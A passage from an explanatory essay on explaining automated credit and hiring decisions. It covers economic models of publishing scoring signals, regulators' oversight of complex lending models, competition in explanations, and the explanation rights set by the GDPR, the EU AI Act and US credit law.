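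Suppose half of 100 applicants are talented. A talented worker produces 15 and anyone else produces nothing. Education adds 4, and the salary is 10. The signal marks 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the others. The paper's formulas give the results below for these illustrative figures. The applicants' total is their salaries minus their spending on education.

| Cost of education for talented people / for others | Company's profit, secret → published | Applicants' total, secret → published |
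|---|---|---|
| 11 / 12 | 100 → 0 | 500 → 0 |
| 6 / 12 | 100 → 450 | 500 → 200 |
| 1 / 1.5 | 300 → 150 | 375 → 875 |

In the first row, education costs more than the salary, so nobody gets an education. Once the signal is published, the company can't tell applicants apart, so it hires no one.

In the second row, talented applicants don't get an education while the signal is secret, because the signal already gives them an 80% chance of a job. After it is published, they need an education to stand out, and the others can't afford one. The company now hires all 50 talented applicants, who are more productive than before, and nobody else. But the applicants as a group are worse off, because each of the 50 has spent 6 on education and the 10 less talented people who used to be hired no longer are.

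In the third row, education is so cheap that everyone gets it. The company can no longer use it to tell applicants apart but still profits from hiring the whole group, so the applicants gain at the company's expense. Wang and colleagues also report that both sides gain under some conditions where education is moderately cheap and raises productivity enough.

A secret signal that works well can therefore be a reason to publish, because the better it works, the less reason talented people have to invest in anything useful. This depends on whether the company has something useful for applicants to invest in and whether they are able to make the investment. For example, a refused borrower who learns that the lender wants a higher income may have no way to earn more.

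### What a regulator should look at

A lender can also explain its model to a regulator without telling the public. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what a regulator should require when the lender's model is too complex for the regulator to follow. In their main analysis, the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does but sees only a simple summary of the model, a weighted sum of a few input variables that approximates its scores. The regulator's goals also differ from the lender's. It may, for example, want smaller differences between ethnic groups.

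The regulator can ban complex models and dictate every weight in a simple one. Or it can allow any model whose summary meets its conditions, and let the lender choose the rest to predict repayment as well as possible. When the two disagree about the ideal score, the regulator should allow complex models if

error in summarising (lender's ideal score − regulator's ideal score) < error in summarising the regulator's ideal score

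A regulator should allow complex models when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's own ideal. If the disagreement is large and too complicated to describe with a few input variables, a simple model is safer.

The summary should cover the variables on which the lender is most likely to act against the regulator's wishes, even if others explain more of the score. If the regulator is concerned about ethnic differences, those are the variables that best predict a person's ethnicity. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a credit line secured on the borrower's home, which is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a recession. A lender that cares about average results will count it in the applicant's favour, but a regulator worried about recessions won't want that. A summary based on past defaults might describe most of what the model does and still give the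 regulator no control over this variable.

They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, each described by 518 variables. With no regulation, a lender using boosted trees would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model but setting conditions on a general summary of it cut the gap to 0.9 points, and using a summary aimed at ethnic differences brought the gap close to zero. The complex model also still predicted repayment well.

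These results are useful to a regulator, but the lender in the study wasn't trying to fool one. It met the conditions and then aimed for accuracy. Companies can disguise a biased model from attribution methods, so a real regulator should calculate the summary itself. It would also need to know or estimate who belongs to a minority, which Blattner and colleagues estimated from names and places of residence. The refused applicant never sees this explanation, but it could still help them more than a letter would if it led the lender to use a model that approved them.

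### Competition between lenders who explain

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, ask what happens when companies compete partly through their explanations. They remove the usual objections by assuming that explanations cost nothing to produce, don't reduce accuracy, and don't help anyone to game or copy the model. Two companies choose the quality and price of their product. Apart from a fixed amount, a customer gets

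value of quality − price − t × (1 − ξ) × distance

where ξ is how fully the company explains its decisions, from 0 to 1. The distance measures how poorly the company's style of explanation suits that customer, and t is how much customers mind a poor fit.

Under these assumptions, full explanations remove the last term, but they also remove the differences in explanation that let both companies charge more. These differences raise prices because each company has customers who prefer its style. When this preference matters more to customers than quality, and both companies have to explain to the same degree, each can charge t × (1 − ξ). If t is 100, the price is 100 with no explanation, 10 at ξ = 0.9, and zero with full explanations. At a price of zero, the companies can't recover what they have spent on quality, so they leave the market and their customers get nothing.

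The title of the paper makes this sound like a case against regulation in general. In the model, however, requiring explanations at a well-chosen level never leaves society worse off than making them optional, and often leaves it better off. The harm comes from requiring full explanations. Companies that are free to choose may also stop short of full explanations, but not necessarily by much. In the same kind of market, they choose

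ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt)

where β measures the cost of quality. If βt is 1, this is about 97% of a full explanation.

The model is less informative about refused applicants because it has none. Every customer buys from one of the two companies, and explanations matter only because customers have preferences about them. In the model, an explanation can't reveal a false entry in a file or help anyone qualify next time. It also seems unlikely that real lenders can charge higher interest mainly because customers like their explanations.

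Neither this model nor the hiring model used data on real customers. A lender could test the main assumptions by sending more detailed refusal letters to randomly chosen applicants, then recording what they change before reapplying and whether they repay.

### Knowledge that others can build on

These models leave out a reason to value explanations that the economic historian Joel Mokyr gives in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. When people don't know why a technique works, they find it hard to repair or extend, so improvements tend to stop. Mokyr argues that growth continued after the Industrial Revolution because people increasingly understood the techniques they used and could easily get that knowledge.

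For example, Edward Jenner introduced a smallpox vaccine in 1796 without knowing what caused the disease. The next vaccines came about 80 years later, when Louis Pasteur and others were working out that germs cause disease.

A lender that knows only that a signal predicts repayment is in Jenner's position. It can use the signal, but it can't easily tell whether the signal will work in a recession or design a better loan around it. If the lender found out why the signal works and published the reason, other lenders could build on the discovery. That would be good for borrowers, but it gives the lender little incentive to publish.

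Mokyr's argument depends on knowledge about borrowers, though, and an explanation of the network may not provide it. A model can be fully readable and still mislead people about the world, for example by seeming to show that paying tax makes people worse borrowers. People can also confirm a result before they look for an explanation, as they did with Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

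### The right to an explanation in EU law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what that phrase means in a case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given some of her data equal weight and that her credit standing was very good. It withheld further details as a trade secret. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that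 she could check what the agency had told her.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't avoid explaining this by saying its system is complicated. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result.

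For the applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000, this favours a counterfactual explanation. The lender could write that it used only income and debt, and that an income of 35,000 would have led to approval. The formulas for h1, h2 and the score would not be enough, although they explain the decision completely. So a lender could not satisfy the GDPR with an unreadable deduction, even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that it counts as an explanation. If the lender took its reasons from a stand-in model that worked differently from its own, an applicant could also argue that these were not the principles "actually applied".

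A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance. The compromise suits the economics fairly well, because an authority can examine the whole model without giving it to competitors or to people who want to game it.

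These rights cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender can't always avoid them by having an employee sign each refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox puts it.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

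Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and risks. If a bank bought the loan network from another company, its loan officers should learn, for example, that debts above 20,000 count twice. The article gives the refused applicant nothing directly. Its requirements favour a description of the model's general behaviour, with evidence of how well it works.

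Article 86 applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role that the system played in it. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may miss. A loan officer who refused the applicant after seeing a score of 2 would have to say how much the score counted and what else they considered, so explaining the network alone would not be enough.

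Lenders were due to comply with both articles from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since changed the timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for duties, including Article 13, that cover uses such as credit scoring.

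The start date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, which suggests it has applied since 2 August 2026 along with most of the Act. But the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use Article 86 against it before then.

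### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used neural networks to make those decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant can get the specific main reasons for the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires credit bureaus to list the key factors that lowered a person's score. Mohammadi and colleagues report that this has led bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce clearer reasons.

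These rules favour attributions, since a lender has to name the input variables that counted most against the applicant. "Income" or "amount of debt" could be enough, and the lender doesn't have to say how much each one counted or what would have changed the decision.

Attributions depend on a baseline, and the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one. A lender can name the variables on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just qualified. Suppose the loan network's applicants have these averages:

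| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Average of those who only just qualified | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Average of all applicants | 25,000 | 5,000 |

Compared with people who only just qualified, the applicant has a lower income and less debt, so the reason for the refusal is income. Compared with all applicants, they have a higher income and more debt, so the reason is debt. A refusal letter could truthfully give either reason, and the applicant might respond by looking for a better job or paying off a loan. Either response would work here, but they wouldn't learn from the letter that a change of 5,000 is enough.

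| Rule | When it applies | What the refused applicant gets | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Now, for automated decisions | The data used, and perhaps what would have changed the result | Counterfactual explanation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Nothing directly | General description of the model and its limits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Apparently since 2 August 2026, but open to dispute | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Account of the whole decision, including what people did |
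| US credit law | Now | The main reasons | Attribution |

None of these rules requires a lender to explain neurons or circuits to an applicant. Data protection authorities have the strongest power, because the GDPR lets them demand any information they need from a company. An authority with access to the loan network could change one entry at a time and see how the score changes. CK could not do this, and the information she received described her credit standing as very good.
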